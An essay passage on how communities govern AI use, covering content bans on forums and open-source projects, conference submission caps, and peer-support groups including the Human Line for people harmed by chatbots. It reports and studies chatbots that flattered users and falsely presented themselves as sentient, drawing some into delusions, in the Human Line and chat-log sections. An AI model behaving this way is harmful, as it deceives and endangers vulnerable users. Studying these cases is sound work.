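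Both sides had a point. The moderators knew the site and kept it clean, and a company that can cancel their rules at will violates Ostrom's seventh principle, that outside authorities accept a group's right to make its own rules. But the company was also acting as a court of appeal for people whom moderators had suspended on weak evidence. Conboy (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, found that contributors' later objections to the company's AI projects also concerned attribution, payment, autonomy, trust and representation. The company has since experimented with its own AI answers (DevClass, *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*), although the ban still applies to its users.

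The ban's effects are unclear. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit before and after the ban and found that people on Stack Overflow changed how they wrote answers. Other evidence from question-and-answer sites suggests that bans make answering less efficient where models are reliable and members hardly interact, though people then write more informative questions and answers.

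Meanwhile, most of the people who asked questions on Stack Overflow have left. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives 109,120 new questions for November 2022 and 969 for September 2026. The ban is unlikely to be the main reason. By November 2022, the monthly figure had already fallen by almost half from its March 2014 peak of 207,169, and programmers can now ask an AI model instead. A company executive, in a reply reported in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), said that the knowledge is still there and people just reach it differently. That is true of the old answers, but the site depends on people bringing new problems to it, and a rule that keeps out bad material does not make them do so.

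### Wikipedia's test for unreviewed text

In August 2025, editors of the English-language Wikipedia agreed that an administrator could delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed signs that nobody had reviewed the AI's output. The signs include sentences addressed to the person who typed the prompt, references to works that don't exist, and citations unrelated to the subject. This approach depends less on guessing whether AI wrote the text, and typical AI phrasing alone is not enough to delete a page this way.

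These signs are better evidence than style because they are linked to errors. If a page cites an invented book, its author didn't look the book up, and readers have good reason to doubt the rest of the page. An administrator can confirm in minutes that the book is invented, and an author who thinks the deletion was a mistake can ask for an open review.

The editors later widened the rule. In November 2025 they adopted a guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch, and in March 2026 they prohibited using it to write or rewrite article text. They made exceptions for light copy-editing of one's own writing and for translation, both of which a person must check. Editors still need more than stylistic evidence to impose sanctions. Wikipedia now bans text based on its origin too, but its fast penalty still applies to something another person can verify. Someone who disguises a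 wrong article with real but irrelevant references will take much longer to catch.

### Open-source projects

Open-source software projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers, usually through a pull request, which a maintainer reviews. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, read 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

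They found far fewer bans than Lloyd and colleagues did on Reddit. Of the policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9 per cent forbid it. In an earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), 78 per cent were permissive, so there is no sign of a general move towards prohibition. One likely reason for the difference from Reddit is that maintainers can run a proposed change to see if it works, so its origin matters less.

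Most policies that allow AI set conditions. Two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change and being able to explain it. Almost half require disclosure, and 43 per cent make the human contributor responsible for the result. Maintainers are stricter about AI in conversation than in code. Of the 119 policies that cover comments and discussions, 78 forbid AI there, perhaps because a reviewer who asks a question wants to know whether the contributor understands the answer.

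Projects have conflicting disclosure rules. Some maintainers want the record of each change to include a line crediting the AI as co-author, while the maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, require contributors to delete such lines. The Linux kernel's maintainers stopped requiring contributors to name the model because they didn't want to advertise AI companies. A conscientious person who contributes to several projects can easily break one project's rules by following another's.

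Three well-known projects show how differently maintainers can respond to the same flood of submissions.

In April 2024, the elected council of Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, banned all contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The council can reconsider if somebody makes the case for a tool without these problems. Since nobody can tell for certain how a person wrote a patch, the ban relies mostly on contributors' honesty.

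The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, were more concerned with false alarms. They used to pay people who found security flaws, but the share of reports that proved genuine fell from above 15 per cent in earlier years to below 5 per cent in 2025. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed AI-written reports for much of the decline. He required reporters to disclose AI use and threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted the team's time. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

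Yet curl also gained from AI. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team a list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026 Stenberg said curl was getting less rubbish and a great many good reports, which still took up hours of his day. This supports the argument by Baltes and colleagues that accurate contributions can exhaust reviewers too.

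The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, accept AI-assisted work, but since early 2026 they have required newcomers to find someone to vouch for them before submitting code. According to Hora and colleagues, people who submit obviously bad AI work go on a public list that blocks all their future contributions, and other projects may use the list too. Vouching resembles the way a village decides whom to trust. It also puts competent strangers at a disadvantage, because they have to find a sponsor before anyone looks at their code.

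| | Who makes the rule | What it restricts | How breaches come to light | Heaviest penalty | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | Each forum's moderators | Often all AI content | Members' reports, moderators' suspicion, AI filters | Ban from the forum | Usually the same moderators |
| Stack Overflow | Moderators and the company | All AI text, even rewording | Users' reports, agreed signs of AI text | Suspension | Moderators, then company staff |
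| Wikipedia | Editors, in open discussion | AI-written article text, with exceptions | Invented references and similar signs | Block from editing | Other administrators, open review |
| curl | Lead developer and a small team | Undisclosed AI use, worthless reports | Developers investigate each report | Ban and public ridicule | No separate body |
| Gentoo | Elected council | All AI-assisted contributions | Mostly contributors' honesty | None named in the rule | The council |
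| Ghostty | Maintainers | Bad AI work, newcomers without a sponsor | Maintainers' review | Public block list | No separate body |

### Origin as a stand-in for accuracy

Rules about origin and effort protect reviewers' time. A maintainer who is allowed to close a pull request without comment because it is a long block of unedited text saves the hour a proper review would take. Rules that make people answerable for what they submit also help, because someone who expects questions has a reason to read the code before sending it. These accountability rules work better for regular contributors than for strangers, who lose little if a project bans them.

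Whether a rule against AI output also keeps out errors depends on how much more often AI is wrong than people are. Suppose a site receives 900 answers from people, 10 per cent of them wrong, and 100 from AI. Moderators enforcing a ban on AI answers remove 60 of them and mistakenly remove 40 human ones. They judge by style, so the answers they remove are no more likely to be wrong than others from the same source. The table shows the ban's effect as the AI becomes more accurate.

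| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Wrong answers removed | Correct answers removed | Error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 66 | 14.0% → 11.8% |
| 20% | 16 | 84 | 11.0% → 10.4% |
| 5% | 7 | 93 | 9.5% → 9.8% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a ban that made sense in December 2022 may no longer do so. When half of the AI answers are wrong, the ban removes about a quarter of all the errors. Once the AI makes fewer errors than people, enforcing the ban makes the site slightly less accurate. In every row, most of the answers that moderators remove are correct. There may still be other reasons to keep the ban, such as copyright or a wish to talk to people.

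The 40 people whose answers disappeared by mistake would also find it difficult to clear their names, because someone accused of using AI can hardly prove that they didn't. A rule about checking is easier to enforce fairly than a rule about origin, since someone accused of not checking can produce the page they consulted or the test they ran. The experiments on faulty records described earlier suggest that fair enforcement also matters for cooperation, because people who did their share and were penalized anyway became less willing to contribute.

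Disclosure rules avoid some of this by letting contributors admit to using AI without penalty. Under their policy, the maintainers of Deno, a system for running web code outside a browser, do not penalize declared AI use, but they reject work if they suspect the contributor hid their use of AI. The maintainers of Kornia, a computer-vision library, ask contributors to label work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and promise not to punish anyone for confusing the last two. Labels help reviewers decide what to check more closely, but they do not show whether the contributor checked the work, and a contributor can comply fully by honestly labeling work that looks polished but is wrong.

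Some maintainers have begun to ask for evidence about the work itself. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 separate AI policy files, 84 of which dated from 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised half of them. One revision required proof that AI-assisted changes work. Another required contributors to provide evidence instead of getting permission. Both revisions are closer to the salsa rule than to a ban, and the purchasing office could copy them by accepting any letter that cites the contract page for each date, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

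### When effort stops rationing papers

Researchers long managed without a limit on how many papers a person could post or submit. Writing a paper took months, which kept numbers down, and people had reputations to protect. AI has weakened the first restraint by speeding up the writing. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had already grown from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025.

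On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

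One month's figures can't show that the cap failed. The rise was 4.4 per cent in a month that was a day longer, and it might have been larger without the cap. But most researchers never post three papers in a month, so a cap of two still lets them post more than they used to. The cap applies to the submitter, so a team of five could post ten papers by taking turns. It also treats a careful third paper the same as a careless one.

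STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to measure something closer to quality. Its organisers wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Experimental rules for the 2027 conference limit each author to five submissions, make all submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

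These rules allow AI but require authors to understand their work, which they can demonstrate and an expert can judge. The rules also put the author's reputation at stake before anyone has reviewed the paper. They did not keep the number of submissions down. In November 2026, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received. If every video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take about 278 hours. An author can also understand a proof well and still miss a mistake in it.

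In both cases, formal limits replaced restraint that had not needed a rule before. The villagers Ostrom studied also wrote down limits when pressure on a resource grew, but they based them on how many animals the pasture could feed or how much water the canal carried. A cap of two or five papers would be comparable if arXiv and STOC based it on how many papers their reviewers can read properly.

### Harré's workshop and the verification layer

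The communities described so far wrote their rules after problems arose, but a few researchers have started from theory. *TRACE* (2026), for example, draws on Ostrom to propose principles to help social scientists organise AI-assisted work, partly because one author's AI output can end up in the work of a co-author who never used AI.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, describes a workshop curriculum for university researchers and says that it applies all eight of Ostrom's principles. Participants first set a boundary by agreeing on what help from AI is acceptable in each phase of research. They then monitor one another by checking citations and the origins of data, so nobody has to pay for an inspector. If someone breaks the agreement, "response protocols" begin with a mild correction and go up to compulsory disclosure.

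Unlike most of the rules above, this one requires peers to look at the content. An invented citation is a hidden failure that a colleague can find if they open the source. Harré calls the work a pilot but reports no outcomes, such as how many false citations participants caught or whether they kept checking after the workshop. He also explains only three of the eight principles in any detail, so the claim that the curriculum embodies all eight is only about how it was designed.

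Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose recording the checks that researchers already do. One scientist may test a key step in a proof and another may run the code, but their findings usually stay in private notes. Each would instead record which claim they checked, in which version of the paper, how thoroughly and with what evidence. They would also disclose any AI use and conflicts of interest.

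An eight-level scale would distinguish these checks by depth. Level 0 is a note that a paper is relevant, and level 1 is a summary of its argument. Level 2 is a check of one citation or one step of a proof, and level 3 is a substantial audit of the method. Level 4 means running the authors' code, and level 5 means recreating the results by much the same procedure. Level 6 requires new, independent evidence, and level 7 means that others have used the result successfully. Readers could then see, for example, that fifty people had found a paper relevant but none had checked its central proof.

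Contributors would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, which would directly counter the cascades described earlier. Zong and Zhang would verify everyone's identity privately but let people publish under a pseudonym, so that a junior researcher can criticise a senior one.

The system would also suggest what to check next. For each claim, person and depth of check, it would multiply six quantities and divide by the expected cost:

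priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × gain) / cost

Fit is how competent the person is for the task, value is how much depends on the claim, and gain is how much a check of that depth would add. If one claim is three times as uncertain as another and twice as neglected, but takes twice as long to check, it gets 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 times the priority, all else being equal.

Because the formula multiplies by uncertainty, it can miss hidden failures. If everyone is confident about a claim, its uncertainty is close to zero, and so is its priority, however wrong the claim may be. In the purchasing office, the formula would send people to check the renewal dates they already distrust instead of the delivery terms, even after a change to the model had made the delivery terms unreliable. Some checks would still have to go to randomly chosen answers. Zong and Zhang present the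 formula as a starting point, with its terms to be estimated in pilots, but report no pilot or outcome data. They also warn that the system could fail by rewarding the number of checks instead of the evidence in them.

### How the communities score on Ostrom's principles

The marks below are judgements about each community's rules and known practice, and another reader might rate several of them one step higher or lower. They leave out arXiv and STOC because their organisers set limits for people who mostly had no part in the decision. Monitoring has two rows, and "the state of the resource" here means the accuracy of the AI-assisted contributions.

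| Principle | Reddit forums | Stack Overflow | Wikipedia | curl | Gentoo | Ghostty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Rules that fit, fair returns | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 3. Collective choice | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Monitoring of conduct | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
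| 4. Monitoring of the resource | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| 6. Conflict resolution | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7. Outside recognition | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Nested layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

Boundaries are the easiest principle to meet, since a moderator can write a "no AI" rule in a minute. In all six communities, the monitors are themselves members, a feature the table doesn't list separately. Cox and colleagues, in their review of natural commons, found this feature among those most strongly associated with success. But no community can reliably tell whether a contributor used AI, and few try to find out whether the contributor checked its output.

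Most communities also have no figure for how often AI-assisted contributions are wrong, or on which tasks. Stack Overflow's votes, Wikipedia's reference checks and ordinary code review catch particular errors but don't measure error rates. Stenberg's figure for the share of reports that were genuine is the nearest equivalent to the engineers' safe yield for Raymond Basin. The curl team could see from it that something had gone badly wrong, and it gave them grounds for removing the reward. But it covers all reports and doesn't compare those written with AI to the rest.

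Penalties tend to go straight from closing a contribution to excluding the person. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against poor AI work in the policies they read, of which 91 were closing pull requests, 39 were bans and only 4 involved a label. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, use a milder step. They mark a suspicious submission "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person replies, so an innocent contributor only has to reply. The maintainers of Oxc, a set of programming tools, close poor AI work the first time and ban people who keep sending it. By comparison, Maine's lobster fishers, whom Harré cites as an example of a successful commons, start with a verbal warning, then interfere with an intruder's traps, and only after that destroy gear or shut anyone out.

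A severe first penalty is easier to understand where offenders are strangers. *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on the Python language's forum, began with one user's AI-written reply. The moderators later banned that user permanently, though for copying other people's old questions and adding links to promote a site. Graduated sanctions rely on the offender still being there next month and caring what the others think. Both are true of ten colleagues, so they have less reason to copy the harsh rules of open forums than the milder ones.

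Independent appeals are often missing too. Wikipedia and Gentoo have someone other than the original accuser hear complaints, but in many subreddits and small projects the person who imposed the penalty also decides whether it was fair. The members are busy volunteers, and a second hearing takes up more of the attention that the rule was meant to save. A purchasing office could keep its hearings short with a rule that requires people to check AI output, since a colleague who disputes a reminder would only have to show which page of the contract she read.

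## What peer-support groups can and cannot correct

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) has no fines and no moderators who can suspend a member, yet people have used it to stop drinking since 1935. Its members influence one another through shared experience, mutual help and regular company, all of which commons research mostly leaves out. Since 2025, people harmed by long conversations with AI chatbots have run a support group called the Human Line. It is probably the nearest thing so far to mutual aid for misplaced trust in AI, although its members suffered much more serious harm than being given a wrong renewal date.

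### How members help one another

In *Experiential Knowledge*, the sociologist Thomasina Borkman (1976) distinguished what people learn by living through a problem from what professionals learn in training. For example, someone who has stopped drinking can explain how to get through a wedding without a drink, while a doctor can explain what alcohol does to the liver. Experiential knowledge also includes people's conviction that what they learned is true because they lived through it. One person's experience may be unusual, but when many members compare theirs, they can see which parts of the problem they share.

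The comparison matters because people can be sure of something and still be wrong. Someone who has talked for weeks to a chatbot that claims to be conscious also has first-hand experience, and may be just as sure of what that experience means.

Giving help can also benefit the helper. Frank Riessman's *The "Helper" Therapy Principle* (1965) suggested that helpers feel more capable and persuade themselves while persuading others. *Helping Other Alcoholics in Alcoholics Anonymous and Drinking Outcomes* (Pagano, Friend and colleagues, 2004) found some support for this among people who had been through treatment. Over the following year, 40 per cent of those who helped other alcoholics stayed sober, compared with 22 per cent of those who didn't. But people who are doing well may simply have more energy to help.

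Groups also reduce shame, which otherwise keeps people from learning how common their problem is. Because members meet regularly, somebody notices when one stops coming.

### How AA manages with few penalties

Bill Wilson, co-founder of Alcoholics Anonymous, published the Twelve Traditions, its rules for groups, in 1946. Groups had invented their own entry requirements over the previous decade. Wilson later wrote that if all of these requirements had applied everywhere, nobody could have joined.

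Under AA's Traditions, the only requirement for membership is a desire to stop drinking. Each group runs its own affairs except where they affect other groups or AA as a whole, and its leaders serve the members without governing them. Groups fund themselves and refuse outside money. AA takes no side in public controversies, and members stay anonymous in the press.

AA partly matches Ostrom's design principles, since members make their own decisions and small groups belong to a larger body. But AA admits anyone who says they want to stop drinking, and it has no graduated sanctions. A member who drinks starts counting sober days again and can come to the next meeting. A group may ask someone who disrupts a meeting to leave, but it does not punish people for ignoring its advice. Wilson thought punishment was unnecessary because drinking again would hurt the member more than any penalty could.

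The purchasing colleagues can't rely on that, because someone who skips a check usually suffers nothing.

### How well peer support works

The strongest evidence on AA comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder* (Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri, 2020) covered 27 studies with 10,565 participants. In most of the studies, researchers randomly assigned people either to counselling that encouraged them to attend AA or to another treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Simply comparing people who choose to attend AA with those who don't would be misleading, because those who attend may be more determined to stop drinking.

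In two trials with 1,936 participants, 42 per cent of the people in AA-oriented programmes had stayed completely abstinent after a year, compared with 35 per cent of those in other treatments. For people who did drink, the programmes reduced the amount about as well as the other treatments did. Kelly and colleagues attribute the advantage in abstinence largely to people continuing to attend AA after the counselling ended. But the trials mostly tested AA combined with professional encouragement, so they are weaker evidence about people who attend without it.

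The results for mental health are more modest. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of group peer support interventions for people experiencing mental health conditions* (Lyons, Cooper and Lloyd-Evans, 2021) covers eight randomised trials with 2,131 participants. Group peer support may slightly improve people's overall sense of recovery, but the reviewers found no clear effect on clinical symptoms, or on hope or empowerment measured separately. Six of the eight trials had a high or unclear risk of bias.

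Members can also benefit without changing their minds. *It Was Like a Little Family* (Sears, 2026) describes a British study of online groups for people who hear voices. The groups helped members feel less isolated, get on better with their voices and imagine a more hopeful future. None of this required members to agree on what the voices were. A friendly group of AI users could similarly make its members feel better about a tool without helping them judge it more accurately.

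### How the Human Line began

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over weeks of conversation, the chatbot convinced him that he had invented mathematics that could break encryption. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he tried to warn government authorities in Canada and the United States. When nobody answered, he began to doubt the claims. He put them to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible.

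A relative of Etienne Brisson, a young businessman in Quebec, spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson found little help, so he searched Reddit for similar cases and invited people to describe theirs on an online form. He wrote to about 25 people in the first week. About ten replied, and six of them described a death or a stay in hospital. A man who calls himself Dex had also gone to Reddit, after his wife began communicating with what she took to be spirits inside ChatGPT.

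Brooks, Brisson, Dex and one other person started a group chat, whose members call their episodes "spirals". Brisson's organisation, the Human Line Project, runs the group, collects reports of harm and campaigns for regulation. He founded the project in March 2025 according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, or that summer according to Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*.

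Futurism reported in July 2025 that the group had just over two dozen active members. By January 2026 it had about 200, including some relatives and friends of people who had been in a spiral. The Hustle gave the latest figure, some time after April 2026, of about 400 members, with about 20 people attending the video meetings each week.

The group's 400 members are few compared with the number of people who may need help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of mania or psychosis, or about 560,000 people out of 800 million. Even if all 400 members had been among them, the group would have reached only about one in 1,400. OpenAI's estimate does not measure how many of them became ill because of the chatbot.

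At first, members spent much of their time reading transcripts of chatbot conversations and learning how language models work. They now mainly support one another, and the moderators make clear that this is no substitute for therapy. Members share pictures of their pets and meals, remind each other to go outside, and meet every week to make art. If they feel lonely, they can talk to each other instead of going back to a chatbot.

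### Rules the group learned to make

The group was easier to join at first, and several people who were still in a spiral got in. They posted long, often AI-written essays about their beliefs and argued with members who doubted them. The moderators adopted most of their current practices in response to this or to other problems that came up as the group grew.

| Problem | What the moderators do |
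|---|---|
| People still deep in a delusion disrupted the group | Meet each applicant by video call before letting them in |
| Newcomers think their experience is unique | Ask them to write an introduction, which they can compare with everyone else's |
| Relatives find it painful to hear a delusion discussed in detail | Give relatives and former users separate channels and video calls |
| Members go back to their chatbot | Contact them and make sure they know they can return |

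The video call sets a clear boundary, which is Ostrom's first principle. The group is stricter than AA about who may join but similarly forgiving of relapse. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that some people relapse, return after three days and need another week or ten days to recover. A penalty would make it harder for them to come back and might leave them with only the chatbot to talk to.

The two sides are only partly separated. Most channels and one of the weekly calls are open to everyone. Dex finds it hardest when someone who has recently left a spiral still speaks of their chatbot with reverence. But he and others value the contact, because relatives learn why the chatbot was so attractive, and former users see what their absence did to a family. James, a moderator from New York State who once spent $900 on equipment to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, says that members disagree with him and reply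 slowly, which the chatbot never did.

In other ways the Human Line does the opposite of what AA's Traditions recommend. Brisson funds it with money from his earlier businesses, and told The Hustle that he could keep doing so for about another year and a half. Brooks, its first employee, is suing OpenAI. AA avoids this kind of money and controversy to protect its unity. But publicity has brought the Human Line members whom an anonymous group might never have reached.

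### Why near-identical stories persuade

James was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the *New York Times*. A few paragraphs in, he realised that the same thing had happened to him. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching other AI models to feel empathy. When he saw Brooks on television, he noticed that the chatbot had made very similar claims to both of them, and he wondered what the odds of that were.

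In an invented example, a chatbot tells a user that he alone can make a certain discovery. If he is unique, there is a 1 per cent chance that a stranger's story will closely match his. If the chatbot says such things to many people, the chance is 50 per cent, so a match is 50 times as likely if he is not unique.

| Matching stories read | User who starts with a 10% doubt | User who starts with a 0.01% doubt |
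|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 85% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 20% |
| 3 | more than 99.9% | 93% |

The first user needs only one story, whereas the second needs three and has to keep reading after the first two fail to convince him. This fits Brisson and Brooks's report that they succeed most often with people who have already begun to doubt. It also suggests why the introductions help, since some newcomers say nothing for days while they read them all.

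The moderators find scientific delusions easier to correct than spiritual ones, partly because other people can test a claim about encryption. Hearing matching stories is also less likely to weaken a spiritual belief, because someone who thinks that spirits speak to many people through chatbots would expect strangers to report the same messages. Brooks says that some people no longer need the chatbot, because they see their delusion in everything.

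Hearing similar stories can also reinforce a mistake. Futurism reported that a developer who searched the web for phrases from one woman's delusions found hundreds of posts and manifestos by people who seemed to be in the same state. Those people could have found each other just as easily and taken the resemblance as proof that they were right. In the Human Line, newcomers hear similar stories from people who have since changed their minds and can explain why.

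### What the chat logs show

Members' stories might seem alike partly because members have told them to each other so often. The chat logs are better evidence, since the chatbots' messages were written before the users compared their experiences. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of the users came from a support group, and the Human Line passed on some of the logs with names removed.

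The researchers drew up 28 labels for things that users and chatbots said, and had a language model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 labelling decisions, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 78 per cent of the time.

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Across all the logs, the chatbots told users in 37.5 per cent of their messages that the users or their ideas had great significance. Nine of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers can't tell whether the romance prolonged the conversation or attached users talked for longer.

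Some of this similarity comes from how Moore and colleagues chose the logs. They left out any without signs of delusion, and they had no ordinary users for comparison, so the study can't show how common such conversations are. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for flattery, more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 70 per cent in another. But it confirms that members are right to see a pattern, and that they had not each been unusually gullible in a different way.

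Flattery from a chatbot may mislead even careful people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which some users become confident of false beliefs even though they weigh evidence perfectly. Restricting the chatbot to true statements makes this less common but does not prevent it, because the chatbot can still choose the true statements that please the user. Another person would be more likely to balance those statements with objections.

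Transcripts can also help people who never join a group. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned the conversations of 18 users who reported spirals into 677 test cases and found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of a spiral. Developers can rerun such a test whenever they change a model, which they could not do with a story told in a support meeting.

### Does the group help people recover?

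Nobody seems to have published a study of whether joining the Human Line helps. Its moderators say they have brought several people back from the edge of a breakdown, but they also run the group and campaign on the issue. In the three best-documented cases, the person began to doubt before joining, Brooks after asking Gemini, James after reading a newspaper and Nicholls after watching television. Other people's stories clearly mattered to James and Nicholls, but these cases show less about what membership adds.

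*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest data set, 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line through its website. Eight reports (4 per cent) mentioned recovery, and 30 described ongoing symptoms. The 4 per cent is not a recovery rate, because people filled in the form to report harm and the version for relatives did not ask about recovery. The study also did not record who had joined the support group, and Brisson is one of its authors.

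The reports do show why relatives are important. About 60 per cent of the 90 reports by relatives, friends and others close to the user described someone who could no longer see that anything was wrong, compared with about 22 per cent of the 95 reports by users themselves. The relatives may have been describing worse cases, but people in a delusion are also less able to recognise and report it. Morrin and colleagues warn that the reports were unverified and cannot show whether chatbots caused the harm.

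A better study could use the method of the AA trials. Clinics that treat people after a spiral could offer all of them the usual care and randomly choose half to get active help with joining the group. Six months later, researchers would compare how firmly people in the two halves held their beliefs, how isolated they were and how they used chatbots. This would separate the effect of the group from recovery that had often begun before people joined. The study would need several clinics, because it would take well over a thousand patients to reliably detect an improvement as small as the one in the AA trials.

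### When AI writes the replies

People join support groups to hear from others who have been through the same thing, and AI can now write such messages convincingly. For *PeerPen*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool into a copy of Reddit and asked 15 people to answer real posts from online mental health communities with it. One button drafted a whole reply, and another suggested changes to the person's own draft.

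The tool eased a provision problem. Eight of the 15 participants mostly read such communities without posting, often because they feared saying the wrong thing, and several said the tool would make them more willing to reply. They rated the resulting replies about 4.6 out of 5 for empathy. People who wrote a reply first and then used the suggestions felt that it was their own, while those who started from an AI draft felt more like proofreaders.

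Yet some participants who liked the replies still thought it wrong to use AI for them. One said she would be very upset to receive such a message and would see it as a violation of trust. A community moderator thought that someone in crisis might feel worse on learning that the person replying hadn't bothered to write. Participants also expected that once such tools were common, readers would doubt every reply, including those written without AI. The researchers call this "authorship spillover". A few unchecked answers can do similar damage to an office's shared folder, but here even good AI replies could cause it.

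The participants predicted this loss of trust, but the researchers did not measure it. They also interviewed people mainly as writers of support, not as people in need of it. Several communities refused to help with recruitment because the subject was sensitive or because of their rules on research, so the strongest opponents of AI replies probably did not take part.

If the prediction is right, a group like the Human Line would suffer more than most groups. Three matching stories can persuade a newcomer only if the newcomer believes that three different people lived through them. If one person could have used a chatbot to write all three, the match is much weaker evidence. The video calls offer some protection, because members can see and hear who is speaking.

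### What carries over to ordinary work

The ten purchasing colleagues could compare mistakes they would otherwise keep to themselves. A colleague who finds a wrong renewal date in her letter may think she asked the question badly or copied the answer carelessly, so she corrects it and says nothing. If three colleagues admit to the same mistake in one week, they can see that the tool is probably at fault.

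People have to feel safe enough to admit mistakes they made with AI, and many already hide their use of it at work. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) expected better-run nursing teams to make fewer drug errors, but found that they had higher recorded rates. Her explanation was that nurses in those teams were more willing to report errors. She studied only eight hospital units, but the same could happen in an office. If an experienced colleague began a meeting by describing her own mistake, the number of known errors might rise without the tool or anyone's work getting worse.

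The colleagues have much less reason to seek out such a meeting. People come to the Human Line after losing a marriage, a job or several months of their lives. Someone who relies too much on an office tool usually hasn't noticed anything wrong and doesn't think of the tool as part of who they are. A voluntary lunchtime session on AI errors would probably attract the people who already check its output, while ten minutes in a meeting everyone attends anyway would also reach the others.

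Peer support might help most by getting people to check AI output when the answer is easy to verify. Correcting a renewal date takes less persuasion than disproving a new theory of mathematics, because opening the contract settles the question. Peer support would help less with questions that have no clear answer, such as whether an AI-written letter will offend a supplier, because colleagues can only compare opinions.

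The office also has a more complicated aim than most support groups. AA members try not to drink at all, and each of them knows whether they have succeeded. Brooks and Brisson have largely stopped using AI. But the colleagues need to rely on the tool for delivery terms and check it on renewal dates, and a series of stories about failures could easily put them off using it for either. Not everyone who has been through a spiral wants to give up AI. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through one. One would not stop using chatbots because the gain in productivity was too great. Another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

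Riessman's idea about helpers may suit the office better than the idea of a support group. The colleague who trusts the tool most could teach newcomers where it fails. To prepare, he would have to check some answers against the contracts and count both the right and the wrong ones. This might convince him of the tool's limits without anyone having to accuse him of trusting it too much.

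## What groups need from employers, AI companies and public bodies

The ten purchasing colleagues have no say over the AI model they use, unlike the irrigators near Valencia, who approved the rules for their own canals in 1435. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gave notice on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. A group that had spent a year learning where that model failed had 60 days to start again with another. Anthropic also removed the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the October 2026 version of its interface for programmers. Testers can use that setting to make results easier to repeat.

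The colleagues can still decide whom their rules cover, watch one another's work and choose penalties, but three of Ostrom's principles depend on people outside the office. Collective choice is missing because the people who rely on the model have no vote on changes to it. Recognition is weak because the AI company has no duty to deal with them as a group, and their employer can usually overrule any norm they develop. Nested levels are also missing, because there is no body between ten colleagues and a company with millions of customers, whereas farmers on a side channel can take a complaint to the users of the main canal.

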